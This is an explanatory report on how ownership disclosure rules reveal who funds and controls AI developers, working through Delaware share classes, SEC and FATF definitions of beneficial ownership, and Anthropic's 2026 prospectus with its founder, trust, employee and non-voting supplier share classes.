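# Who owns and controls AI companies: what disclosure rules reveal

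## What it means to own or control a company

Ownership disclosure rules are laws that require companies or their investors to state who holds a company's shares and who can direct its affairs. Legislators wrote most of these rules to protect investors or to catch money launderers. The rules now also provide some of the little hard evidence about who owns and controls the companies that build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, grew large with private funding and for years did not have to publish a list of their shareholders.

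In ordinary speech, an owner is someone who paid for a thing, decides what happens to it and keeps what it earns. In a company, different people can hold these roles, so it helps to ask separately who supplied the money, who holds the votes, and who can decide what the company does. The law of Delaware, the US state where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, makes it easy to divide the roles this way. A share there is a bundle of rights, as the Delaware judge Laster (2023) put it in *Colon v. Bumble, Inc*. The company's charter, its founding document, can strengthen some of those rights, weaken others, and remove a few, including the right to vote.

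### One startup, three answers

Suppose two founders set up an AI company, Marram Labs, in Delaware. They take 20 million shares with ten votes each and pay almost nothing for them. Venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies hoping to sell them later at a profit, pay $300 million for 25 million shares with one vote each. Staff receive 15 million one-vote shares as part of their pay. A large cloud computing company then invests $1.2 billion, half of it in computing time, for 40 million shares with no votes. A trust set up to protect Marram's mission receives a single share, which earns nothing but lets the trust elect three of the five directors.

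| Holder | Money supplied | Economic interest | Voting power | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | $1.2 billion | 40% | 0% | none |
| Venture funds | $300 million | 25% | 10.4% | outvoted |
| Founders | almost none | 20% | 83.3% | two |
| Staff | none (work) | 15% | 6.3% | outvoted |
| Trust | none | 0% | only for directors | three |

Economic interest here means a holder's share of the company's profits and sale value. Voting power means a holder's share of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. The cloud company supplied 80% of the money, the founders hold five-sixths of the votes, and the trust picks most of the board.

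The board matters because shareholders do not run companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the charter gives that power to someone else. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching texts, adds that shareholders have weak rights to oversee the business. Marram's founders can win most shareholder votes, but as shareholders they cannot order the release of a new model. The directors can do that and can also replace the chief executive.

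Whether the trust can keep its position depends on who can rewrite the rules that created it. Anthropic has a trust of this general kind. In a guide to how OpenAI and Anthropic govern themselves, the blogger jeanne-s (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that large enough supermajorities of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Contracts can also shift the power to decide, without involving any votes. In a case about the investment bank Moelis, a Delaware court struck down an agreement that gave one stockholder a long list of such powers. According to PierFerd's *Moelis and Its Aftermath*, the court noted that the bank could have reached most of the same result through its charter or with a "golden share", which carries control rights but no economic rights. The trust's share in Marram is a golden share. Delaware's governor signed an amendment to the law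 on July 17, 2024, and the Delaware Code now lets a company make such contracts with present or future stockholders despite the board's general authority. According to Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations*, these contracts may ban specified actions, require someone's consent before the company acts, or commit the company to act in a certain way. Such a contract could let Marram's cloud company, which has no votes, veto any purchase of computing from the cloud company's competitors.

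Formal powers can also fail in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its authority to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reversed the decision within days under pressure from investors and staff, as jeanne-s recounts. Nobody could have predicted the reversal from a list of shareholders.

### How an AI startup raises money

Founders and staff usually hold common shares, which are paid last when a company distributes money. Investors usually want preferred shares. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* allows a company to give these shares a prior claim on dividends and on the proceeds if it winds up, and to make them convertible into another class. With these preferences, a shareholder's economic interest is not one fixed percentage. If Marram's charter entitles investors to their $1.5 billion back before anyone else is paid, and the company sells for $1.5 billion, the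 founders and staff get nothing for their 35% of the shares.

A company can also adjust the votes its shares carry. Delaware permits shares with full, limited or no voting powers, and founders who want to raise outside money while keeping control often use shares with ten votes each. At that ratio, Laster observed, insiders can keep firm control with only 10% of the economic ownership. Out of 100 shares, ten with ten votes each carry 100 votes, and the other ninety, with one vote each, carry 90. Bumble, the dating-app company in his case, tied the number of votes to the identity of the holder. An ordinary Bumble share carried ten votes if it belonged to the founder or to the investment firm Blackstone, and one vote if it belonged to anybody else. Bumble also issued one share of a second class to each of them, and those two shares together carried more than 593 million votes. The founder and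 Blackstone held 92.2% of the voting power in total, so counting shares would have given a badly wrong picture of who controlled the company. Laster upheld the arrangement.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can turn into shares on agreed terms. Suppose Marram's cloud company lends another $400 million, convertible at $40 a share into common stock with one vote per share. Until the cloud company converts the note, it is a creditor for that sum and the shareholder table does not change. After converting, it has 10 million more shares, an economic interest of 45.5% and its first votes, 4% of the total. Swapping debt for shares can change ownership much more. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, agreed in 2025 to a swap that raised two lenders' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%, according to Wachtell Lipton (2026). Morris Nichols' *Chancery Dismisses Stockholder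 Challenge to PBC Change-of-Control Financing* (2026), from the law firm that represented one of the lenders, puts the rescue financing at $20 million.

Staff often receive options, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. An option gives its holder no vote until they buy the shares, so a company's future shareholders can differ a good deal from its current ones.

Training a large AI model takes enormous amounts of computing, so a cloud company can pay for shares in an AI company partly in computing time, known as cloud credits. This form of payment is peculiar to AI finance, but Delaware law allows it because a company may issue stock for cash, property or "any benefit to the corporation". The directors' valuation of that benefit is final unless there is actual fraud. Half of the $1.2 billion in Marram's table could therefore be computing time, valued by Marram's own directors,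 rather than cash the company could have spent elsewhere.

Many investors also invest through a fund or a special purpose vehicle, which is a company or fund that exists to hold one investment for its investors. Marram's shareholder table would then list the vehicle as a single holder, even if hundreds of people had paid into it.

### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters state a public purpose. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen such companies that are publicly traded or plan to be soon. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter.

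Directors of a public benefit corporation have a legal duty to balance stockholders' interests with others, but it is easy to meet. Their decision must be informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The MPower case tested this duty in July 2026. Stockholders complained that directors had passed over alternatives that might have paid more, and the court held that directors of such a company do not have to maximize stockholder value when they approve a change of control. Only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the duty. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. Stockholders in a private company worth $100 billion would therefore need $2 billion of shares to sue, but only $2 million if it were listed. jeanne-s objects that this leaves enforcement to people with strong financial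 reasons not to enforce the mission. Being a public benefit corporation widens what directors may consider, but it does not change who elects them.

### Two legal senses of "beneficial owner"

Disclosure laws try to reveal more than the name on the share register by requiring disclosure of the "beneficial owner". This term has two meanings, which can refer to different people.

The first comes from US securities law, in Rule 13d-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. eCFR's *Determination of beneficial owner* counts as a beneficial owner "any person who, directly or indirectly", by contract, understanding, relationship or otherwise, "has or shares" either voting power or investment power. Voting power is "the power to vote, or to direct the voting of, such security", and investment power is "the power to dispose, or to direct the disposition of, such security".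 The person may be a company, and need not stand to gain financially from the shares.

The second meaning, which national registers build on, comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (March 2023) defines a beneficial owner as "the natural person(s) who ultimately owns or controls a customer" of a bank or similar firm, or the person on whose behalf someone carries out a transaction. The definition also includes those who "exercise ultimate effective control over a legal person or arrangement". A beneficial owner must be a human being. Countries may set a minimum percentage for ownership to count, but it can be no higher than 25%.

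In a hypothetical company, an entrepreneur holds 60% of the shares and a fund holds 40%. A management firm decides how the fund votes its shares and when it sells them, and takes a flat fee. An investor, Ms. Vale, supplied 70% of the fund's money but has no say in either decision. Under the SEC rule, the management firm and anyone who directs it are beneficial owners of the fund's 40% block, but Ms. Vale is not. Her share of the company is 70% of 40%, or 28%. A register with a 25% threshold that counts indirect economic interests would therefore list her and leave out the management firm, which neither owns nor controls the company.

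### Following a chain of ownership

The arithmetic for Ms. Vale works for any chain: multiply the percentages at each link. Suppose instead that Mr. Osei owns 60% of the fund, and that the fund's rules let its majority owner direct it. His economic interest in the company is

0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, or 24%.

If an investor owns 60% of a fund that holds 40% of a company, his economic interest in the company is 24%, just below a 25% threshold. But if he can direct how the fund votes, he controls the votes of the whole 40% block, and under the SEC rule he is the beneficial owner of all of it. Raising his stake in the fund to 63% would bring his economic interest to 25.2%, above the threshold, although his power over the company would not change. Longer chains widen the gap between economic interest and control. Someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third,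 can control the third with an economic interest of about 13%.

The method of counting can therefore matter as much as the threshold. A register that multiplies percentages along the ownership chain would not list Mr. Osei, but one that credits a majority owner with everything the fund holds would. FATF points out that with a 20% threshold, five people with a fifth each would all be beneficial owners, while a company with as few as six shareholders might have none. A startup that has raised money from dozens of funds can easily have no beneficial owner. The fallback in such cases is to record a senior manager, whose name doesn't show who owns the company.

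FATF wants countries to look beyond ownership percentages to extra votes, the power to appoint most of senior management, and debt that converts into voting shares. These tests would identify Marram's founders, who have a 20% economic interest but 83% of the votes. They would be less useful for identifying the people behind the cloud company, Marram's largest funder. If the cloud company's largest human shareholder held 9% of it, that person's indirect interest in Marram would be 3.6%, and a register might list nobody behind the company. FATF concedes that informal control through relatives or associates is even harder to detect.

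Some ownership chains never lead to a person. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, describes a man who sets up company A, which sets up and owns company B. He then transfers his shares in A to B, so that each company owns the other. He still runs the bank accounts and signs the contracts, but only a test of control would identify him.

The SEC rule also treats people as beneficial owners of shares they can obtain within 60 days, for example by using an option or converting a note. The 60-day limit doesn't apply to investors who acquire such rights in order to influence control; they count as owners immediately. The unissued shares are added to the total only when calculating that holder's own percentage. If the cloud company can convert its note at any time, its 10 million potential shares are added to the 15 million common shares that Marram's staff hold, and it has 40% of the class.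 An employee with 3 million shares still has 20% of the original 15 million. The percentages in a correct ownership table can therefore add up to more than 100. The regulation on the ownership tables that companies prepare, as reproduced by FindLaw, uses the same rule and calls for voting power and investment power to be shown separately.

### Why it matters who owns an AI developer

The most direct reason to identify who owns or controls an AI company is accountability for harm. If an AI system does serious damage, a company with few assets may be unable to pay for it, and someone has to establish who was behind the company. The Tax Justice Network considers the extreme case of companies run entirely by an AI system. It would extend the definition of beneficial owner to any human who benefits from the company, so that at least one person remains accountable. It notes that Colombia's definition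 already includes the right to receive dividends.

Foreign influence is another concern. jeanne-s lists funds from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates among Anthropic's investors, and notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged the risks of such states gaining influence over AI. The influence a stake brings depends on its votes, board rights and contracts, which a list of investors doesn't show.

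Conflicts of interest arise when an investor has other dealings with the company. Large technology firms invested in Anthropic as part of cloud and computing partnerships. A cloud company that is both an investor and a supplier earns more as a supplier when the startup spends heavily on computing, even if the other shareholders would benefit from lower spending.

The same investor may also own part of a rival. According to jeanne-s's account of March 2026, Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI and is also one of Anthropic's smaller investors. A shareholder in both companies gains less when one takes customers from the other. That could reduce the pressure to rush model releases, or it could simply weaken competition. Either effect would come from the shareholder's economic interest, so a record that covered only votes would not show it.

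The last issue is concentration of power. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns at up to 100 times their money, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit. According to jeanne-s, the Japanese investor SoftBank offered $30 billion on condition that OpenAI remove the caps, and threatened to reduce the sum to $20 billion otherwise. OpenAI removed them. SoftBank holds an 11% stake, also according to jeanne-s, so its leverage came from the money OpenAI still needed rather than from a majority of votes.

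### What the public sees and what only an authority sees

The charter that a Delaware company files with the state is public. The Delaware Code's *Formation* provisions require the charter to set out the classes of shares and their rights, or to authorize the board to fix those rights later. It must also name the people who formed the company, but it need not name the shareholders.

FATF expects every company to keep a register of its shareholders, but the information it wants open to everyone is limited to the company's name, legal form, address, governing rules and directors. Its standard on beneficial owners covers access for authorities such as the police and financial investigators, and each country decides whether to give the public access too. Merger and foreign-investment reviews, which apply their own tests of control, are also largely confidential. Shareholders have more access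 than the public but less than the authorities. Those of a Delaware company can ask to inspect its books, and a public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders on its mission at least every two years, though it has to publish that report only if its charter or bylaws require it.

While Marram stays private, an outsider with a copy of its charter could learn that shares in one class carry ten votes each and that another class elects three directors, but not who supplied 80% of the money or whether the cloud company has a veto.

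## Stock market prospectuses

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus, which describes its business and its owners. The prospectus makes up most of the Form S-1 registration statement that the company files with the SEC. For a company that has been privately funded, the prospectus is usually the first full statement of who holds its shares. Anthropic's prospectus became public on October 26, 2026, and no other specialist AI developer has published as much about its ownership.

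### What a company must publish

Under the SEC's Regulation S-K, a company's prospectus must name every holder the company knows to have more than 5% of any class of its voting shares. It must also give the holdings of each director and senior executive, however small. These figures use the securities-law definition of beneficial ownership, so they include shares that a person votes on someone else's behalf. The company must describe any dealings worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive, a 5% holder or a close relative of one has a material interest. It must also name existing holders who are selling shares in the offering, even if they own less than 5%.

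The company attaches its charter, bylaws and material contracts as exhibits. Material contracts are, roughly, those outside the ordinary course of business and those the business depends on heavily.

The 5% test covers only voting shares, which is an important limit for AI companies. Marram's cloud company, which holds 40% of the shares but no votes, would not have to appear in the ownership table. A prospectus must still include whatever a reasonable investor would consider important, and a 40% holding surely qualifies, but disclosure would then depend on a judgment about importance instead of a fixed percentage.

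### Confidential drafts

The SEC lets a company submit a draft registration statement for private review. SEC staff send comments and the company revises the draft. The public sees nothing until the company files publicly, which it must do at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. A company that gives up on listing may never have to publish the draft.

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had submitted a draft prospectus. The notice was a few sentences long and said that the company had not yet set a price or a number of shares. OpenAI has also submitted a draft confidentially. Anthropic's draft stayed private for 147 days, during which press reports supplied some of the missing information. In early September, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a page from the research vendor Allmind, still listed the founders' voting terms among the facts missing from public documents.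 Later that month, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its shareholders to approve a special class of stock for the founders. Reuters reporters then saw a copy of the filing. Their article, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), reported the founders' 50.1% share of the vote four weeks before Anthropic had to disclose it. Once the official version was public, investors had 23 days to read it before the company set its price.

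The prospectus also changed between versions. The October version left the price and the number of shares blank. A preliminary version projected stakes of 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The final prospectus put them at 14.6% and 13.4%.

Anthropic priced the shares at $83 on November 18, the day the SEC declared the registration effective, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The offering closed on November 20 with 1.127 billion shares sold, including 147 million that the underwriting banks had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). Of the roughly $93.5 billion raised, about $91.6 billion went to the company, as relayed in overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026), and the rest to existing holders, who sold 23.6 million shares.

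### Five classes of share

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Two give holders a claim on the company's profits and sale value, and the other three only allocate power.

| Class | Holder | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | Yes | One per share, but 49.9% of the general vote in total |
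| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires them |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote here means the vote on matters stockholders decide as a body, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose.

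Class A is the ordinary share that anyone can buy on Nasdaq. Class N carries the same economic interest but no vote. If the business partner holding Class N shares sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to Class A and gain a vote.

Class F is the unusual one. Founders with ten-vote shares lose voting power as the company issues more stock or as they sell. The Class F share instead carries however many votes it takes to reach 50.1%. If Class A holders have 9 billion votes, the single Class F share has

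9 billion × 50.1 ÷ 49.9 ≈ 9.04 billion votes.

If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would have about 10.04 billion votes. New stock can never dilute it.

For everyone else, voting power is a fraction of a fraction. An investor with 10% of all Class A shares has

0.10 × 49.9% = 4.99%

of the general vote. An investor who somehow bought every Class A share would have 49.9% and would still lose to the founders. Anthropic tells buyers in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

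Share counts allow a rough estimate of the gap between ownership and voting power. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares make up 14.6% of the company, which implies a total of about 13.3 billion shares. Excluding the non-voting shares held by Amazon, Google and some smaller holders leaves roughly 9 billion Class A shares. The public investors who paid $93.5 billion in the offering therefore hold about 12% of Class A shares and about 6% of the general vote.

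Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. That is around 1.8% of the company each, or just under 13% together. This is consistent with the stake of about 2% that a person close to the company told reporters Dario Amodei held, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The founders also vote these shares, and if all seven voted them in line with the Class F share, they would cast nearly 60% of the general vote, more than the 50.1% reported in most headlines.

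### The founders' company

The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists its members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic has also described as a co-founder, is not a member. The company told Dina (2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*) that it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". Anthropic evidently does not reserve that title for members of the LLC.

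A majority of the founders who remain in the LLC decides how to vote the share. If no majority can agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders deadlock over a merger and Class A holders favor it by 60 to 40, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40 and the merger passes. Public shareholders decide the result only when the founders deadlock, and even then the founders' own Class A shares still count.

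The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have been in the LLC for 90 days. Any four can direct the majority vote while all seven remain, but if four left, two of the remaining three could direct it.

The founders also don't need to keep much stock. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away up to 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. At that extreme, three remaining founders would together own about 0.1% of the company, and two of them could outvote every other shareholder. By comparison, the insiders in Judge Laster's example keep control with 10% of the economic ownership.

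Shares with unequal votes have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of US listings in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Separating control almost entirely from the founders' shareholdings is much rarer, and a reader who looked only at percentages of stock owned would have missed it.

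### The Trust's majority on the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its mission, elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. Winning the general vote therefore does not give the founders control of the board. The LLC's votes fill the remaining seats.

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) describes the company's seven-seat board shortly before the listing. Common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, holders of voting preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi, and the Trust had the right to fill the other four seats, one of which was empty. The vacancy left six directors, so votes could tie, and the chief executive could then break the tie. Popular AI points out that since the listing, the Trust and the LLC can together elect every director. Outside investors no longer have a class of stock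 that guarantees them a seat.

The Trust currently has four trustees and one vacancy. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by loops, although unpublished rules might have qualified this at the time. Anthropic says on the prospectus cover that the Trust's expertise includes AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

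Anthropic states in the filing that the trustees have no authority over management or strategy, so their influence comes mostly from choosing directors and giving advice.

The Trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL. A controlled company doesn't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The Trust is meant to be independent of management, but its control of the company is what legally allows Amodei to serve there.

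### How founders and employees can overrule the Trust

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asks who could say no if commercial interests conflicted with the mission. If the Trust's directors voted to delay a model that the founders wanted to release, the founders could not vote those directors out, because only the Class T share carries the right to remove them. The founders would have to change the rules that give the Class T share its power.

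Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to change the Trust's powers over the trustees' objection, provided the employees agree. The share classes suggest how this would work. The founders start with a majority of the general vote through Class F shares. Employees hold Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters that Popular AI describes as specified protections in the company's structure. A proposal to change the Trust's powers would go to both groups. If the LLC supplied the general vote and the Class E holders approved, the trustees could not stop the change, so the check on the founders is the employees' consent. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employee stock would provide tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

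The strength of this check depends on the employees. They know more about the models than any outside shareholder does. But they also work for the founders, who influence hiring and retention as managers, and many employees own stock that might lose value in a long delay. OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back in 2023 without a formal vote. Anthropic's employees would have one in a similar dispute, and there is no reason in the structure to expect that they would use it to back the board.

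The listing seems to have shifted the power to override the Trust to insiders. Under the earlier supermajority rule, the founders would have needed the support of outside investors. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, found that changing the Trust's provisions there also required approval from 75% of the board. Once the Trust had elected three of five directors, this requirement would have protected it well against charter amendments, though possibly not against changes to the trust agreement, which was then secret.

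The balance shifts again if the founders leave. When Class F ends, the directors will divide into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third of the board comes up for election each year. Many companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point. The Class T share has no expiry date, although Anthropic has also made plans in case it goes away.

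### Amazon, Google and the other suppliers

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but have no ordinary votes. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the final prospectus, which lists stakes of 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, all in Class N. At $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion at the time of the offering.

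These percentages depend on which shares one counts. Reports put Anthropic's valuation at $1.5 trillion, and Amazon's $161 billion is 10.7% of that. The valuation probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those behind staff options and convertible notes, while the 14.6% is based only on issued shares.

Amazon also holds convertible notes that it has not turned into shares. Converting all of them would take it from 1.94 billion shares to about 3.48 billion, or 23.6% of the company. As with Marram's convertible note, only the holder's own unissued shares enter the total:

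3.48 ÷ (13.3 + 1.54) ≈ 23.5%,

which matches the prospectus apart from rounding. A cap prevents Amazon from converting while its stake would exceed 12%. Since its stake on the ordinary count is already 14.6%, either the cap uses a broader count of shares or Amazon cannot convert any more for now. Amazon had the choice of waiving the cap for the listing and declined. A limit that the investor can lift is weak protection for Anthropic, and 23.6% gives a better idea of how much of the company Amazon could end up owning.

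Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold 313 million Class N shares to its suppliers for $26 billion. Google bought about $10 billion of them. The other buyers were Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chipmaker TSMC. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Broadcom's share at about $1 billion and explains that Google's purchase was not all new support. Google had already agreed to provide up to another $20 billion, subject to conditions. The purchase cut that to $10 billion, so Anthropic received some of the money immediately and without conditions.

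Much of the money will go back to Google and Amazon. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power, as Lichtenberg reports from the prospectus. The Google commitment began in April 2026 and averages about $16.5 billion a year, and the Amazon one began a month later and averages about $11 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

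Totals for all suppliers depend on what they include. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in the October filing. Mowshowitz, using the same filing, put all computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the leases appear to be only part of the total. Anthropic's amended filing raised the total to $895.4 billion. The minimum payments to Amazon and Google equal about a quarter of that amount.

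Amazon has a conflict of interest as both a supplier to Anthropic and a shareholder in it. If Anthropic spends an extra $100 with Amazon and gains nothing from it, Amazon takes in $100 as a seller, before its own costs, and loses up to $14.60 as a shareholder. The cloud companies also resell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to their customers for a fee. Their marketplaces accounted for 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and, according to Lichtenberg, about 44% from January to September 2026. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that this gives the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and that they might favor their own computing needs or those of rivals they have invested in. Google competes directly with Claude through its Gemini models.

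None of this lets these companies decide what Anthropic does. Amazon cannot elect a director, and Anthropic spreads its business over several competing suppliers. But Anthropic depends on two suppliers for computing and on three for nearly half its sales, so it will be reluctant to act against their interests, whatever class of stock they hold. Amazon's shares could also gain voting power if it sold its whole stake to an unaffiliated buyer. The shares would then become Class A and carry about 9% of the general vote. That 9% would come entirely from the other Class A holders' 49.9%, so the founders' majority would not change.

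Anthropic also placed 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, in its own Public Benefit Fund. These shares carry no voting rights either, so the fund increases the portion of the company's value held in non-voting shares.

### What the contracts add

The 33 exhibits reveal arrangements that the share classes alone would not. Rijo (2026) went through them on the day of the filing in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The exhibits include the trust agreement and the founders' agreement, so outsiders can now read the rules behind both the Class T and the Class F share. Three weeks earlier, loops could read only the charter and had to presume that the Trust's agreement gave shareholders some way to dissolve the Trust.

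Two of the exhibits are proxies, documents that give a shareholder's votes to someone else. In these, two charities that own Anthropic shares irrevocably give their votes to Dario Amodei. The charities keep the economic interest, but Amodei is a beneficial owner under the SEC's test because he can vote the shares. A list of the charities' holdings would therefore wrongly suggest that they are independent shareholders. The proxies also matter to the founders' pledge to give away most of their stock, because a gift to charity disperses wealth but disperses votes only if the charity is free to cast them.

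Employees who go to work for a competitor lose their Class E stock, and with it their say in the company's future. The rule keeps a rival from gaining influence over the company's protections by hiring its staff.

Another agreement shows how far a supplier's role can stretch. Broadcom leases computing equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has committed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. Anthropic never receives cash under the notes. It owes Broadcom the rent plus 9% interest a year, which joins the debt every quarter. On $1 billion of rent, the debt after one year is

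$1 billion × (1.0225)⁴ ≈ $1.093 billion.

Notes issued during what the agreement calls a breach period carry 13% interest. Broadcom bought shares in November, so it is now a landlord, lender and part-owner. A shareholder table would show only its shares, and a $1 billion holding in a company worth $1.5 trillion is far too small to stand out there.

A company may black out contract terms that it treats as private and that are not material, and Anthropic did so extensively. The redacted terms include the prices of the chips, several conversion prices, the revenue targets that Google can attach to $30 billion of funding, and the computing capacity on which some of Amazon's funding depends. A reader can therefore see that an investor's money depends on Anthropic meeting a target, but not how close the company is to missing it. Such an investor would have the most leverage if Anthropic missed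 the target.

### What outsiders had believed

Before the filing, analysts knew who Anthropic's main backers were but little about the size of their stakes. Anthropic (2025) announced a $13 billion fundraising in September 2025 and named more than a dozen investors, including the Singaporean state fund GIC, but did not say how much any of them owned. Amazon and Alphabet had reported gains on their Anthropic investments in their own accounts, but Fortune still wrote in the headline of *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026), published in June, that the listing would "finally reveal how much".

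Control was harder to predict. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0, with a possible range of 5.5 to 8.5, the widest in its scorecard. It called two of the main questions "binary unknowns": whether a dual-class structure would give Dario and Daniela Amodei control, and whether the Trust would keep its status. Neither question had a yes-or-no answer. Seven founders acting by majority gained control of the general vote, so the Amodeis would need two allies. The Trust kept control of the board, but founders and employees gained the power to override it.

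Others were more confident. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* identified the controlling party as "a mission-focused independent body rather than an individual". *Anthropic's S-1*, a page by the share-trading firm Augment, contrasted the Trust with the extra votes that founders usually demand. Both were reasonable readings at the time, because the Trust had the right to elect most of the board and the Class F share did not yet exist.

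A prospectus can be a limited guide to who controlled an AI company while it was private. Anthropic created its founders' majority for the listing and issued the Class F share immediately before the offering closed. Its prospectus describes the company that investors were about to buy into, and is less reliable on who was in charge while Anthropic grew from a startup into one of the leading AI developers.

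### What Anthropic's prospectus leaves out

An investor could own just under 5% of the roughly 9 billion Class A shares, worth about $37 billion at $83 each, without appearing in the ownership table, unless that investor was a director or executive or was selling in the offering. Augment notes that the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX once held roughly 8% of Anthropic and that its estate sold the stake to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million. A prospectus would not have to name any of those buyers who stayed under the 5% threshold.

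When a fund does appear, the table usually lists its manager, but a sovereign wealth fund or billionaire who supplied most of the money can go unnamed, like Ms. Vale in the earlier example. This is a serious gap for questions about foreign money, since people often want to know where the funds came from.

The founders' deliberations are private as well. Listed companies must publish the totals of each shareholder vote, and these will often show whether the Class F share voted as a block or split in line with Class A, and therefore whether the founders agreed or deadlocked. The totals would not show who was in the majority, who gave way, or what a founder got in return. With seven voters, such details could matter more than anything millions of public shareholders do.

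### SpaceX, Zhipu and MiniMax

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI company xAI in early 2026 and published a prospectus later that year. Anyone who buys SpaceX stock gets a stake in its rocket, satellite and AI businesses together, and xAI no longer has separate shareholders to disclose. The prospectus therefore shows who controls xAI but reveals little about who funded it.

Musk's control rests on a dual-class structure, in which the shares that carry extra votes also have economic value. Benzinga suggested that Anthropic might adopt a similar structure, as Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have. Anthropic's founders share a vote that has no economic value, and they must agree among themselves to use it. Control of xAI is easier to trace because it leads to one man.

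The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Hong Kong's exchange asks a company to describe the investors who bought in before the listing, including what they paid and who owns or controls them. These disclosures reveal many holders whom a 5% rule would miss. Zhipu's backers include funds linked to Chinese local governments, and MiniMax's strategic investors include the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent. Alibaba and Tencent also develop rival models of their own, as do Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic.

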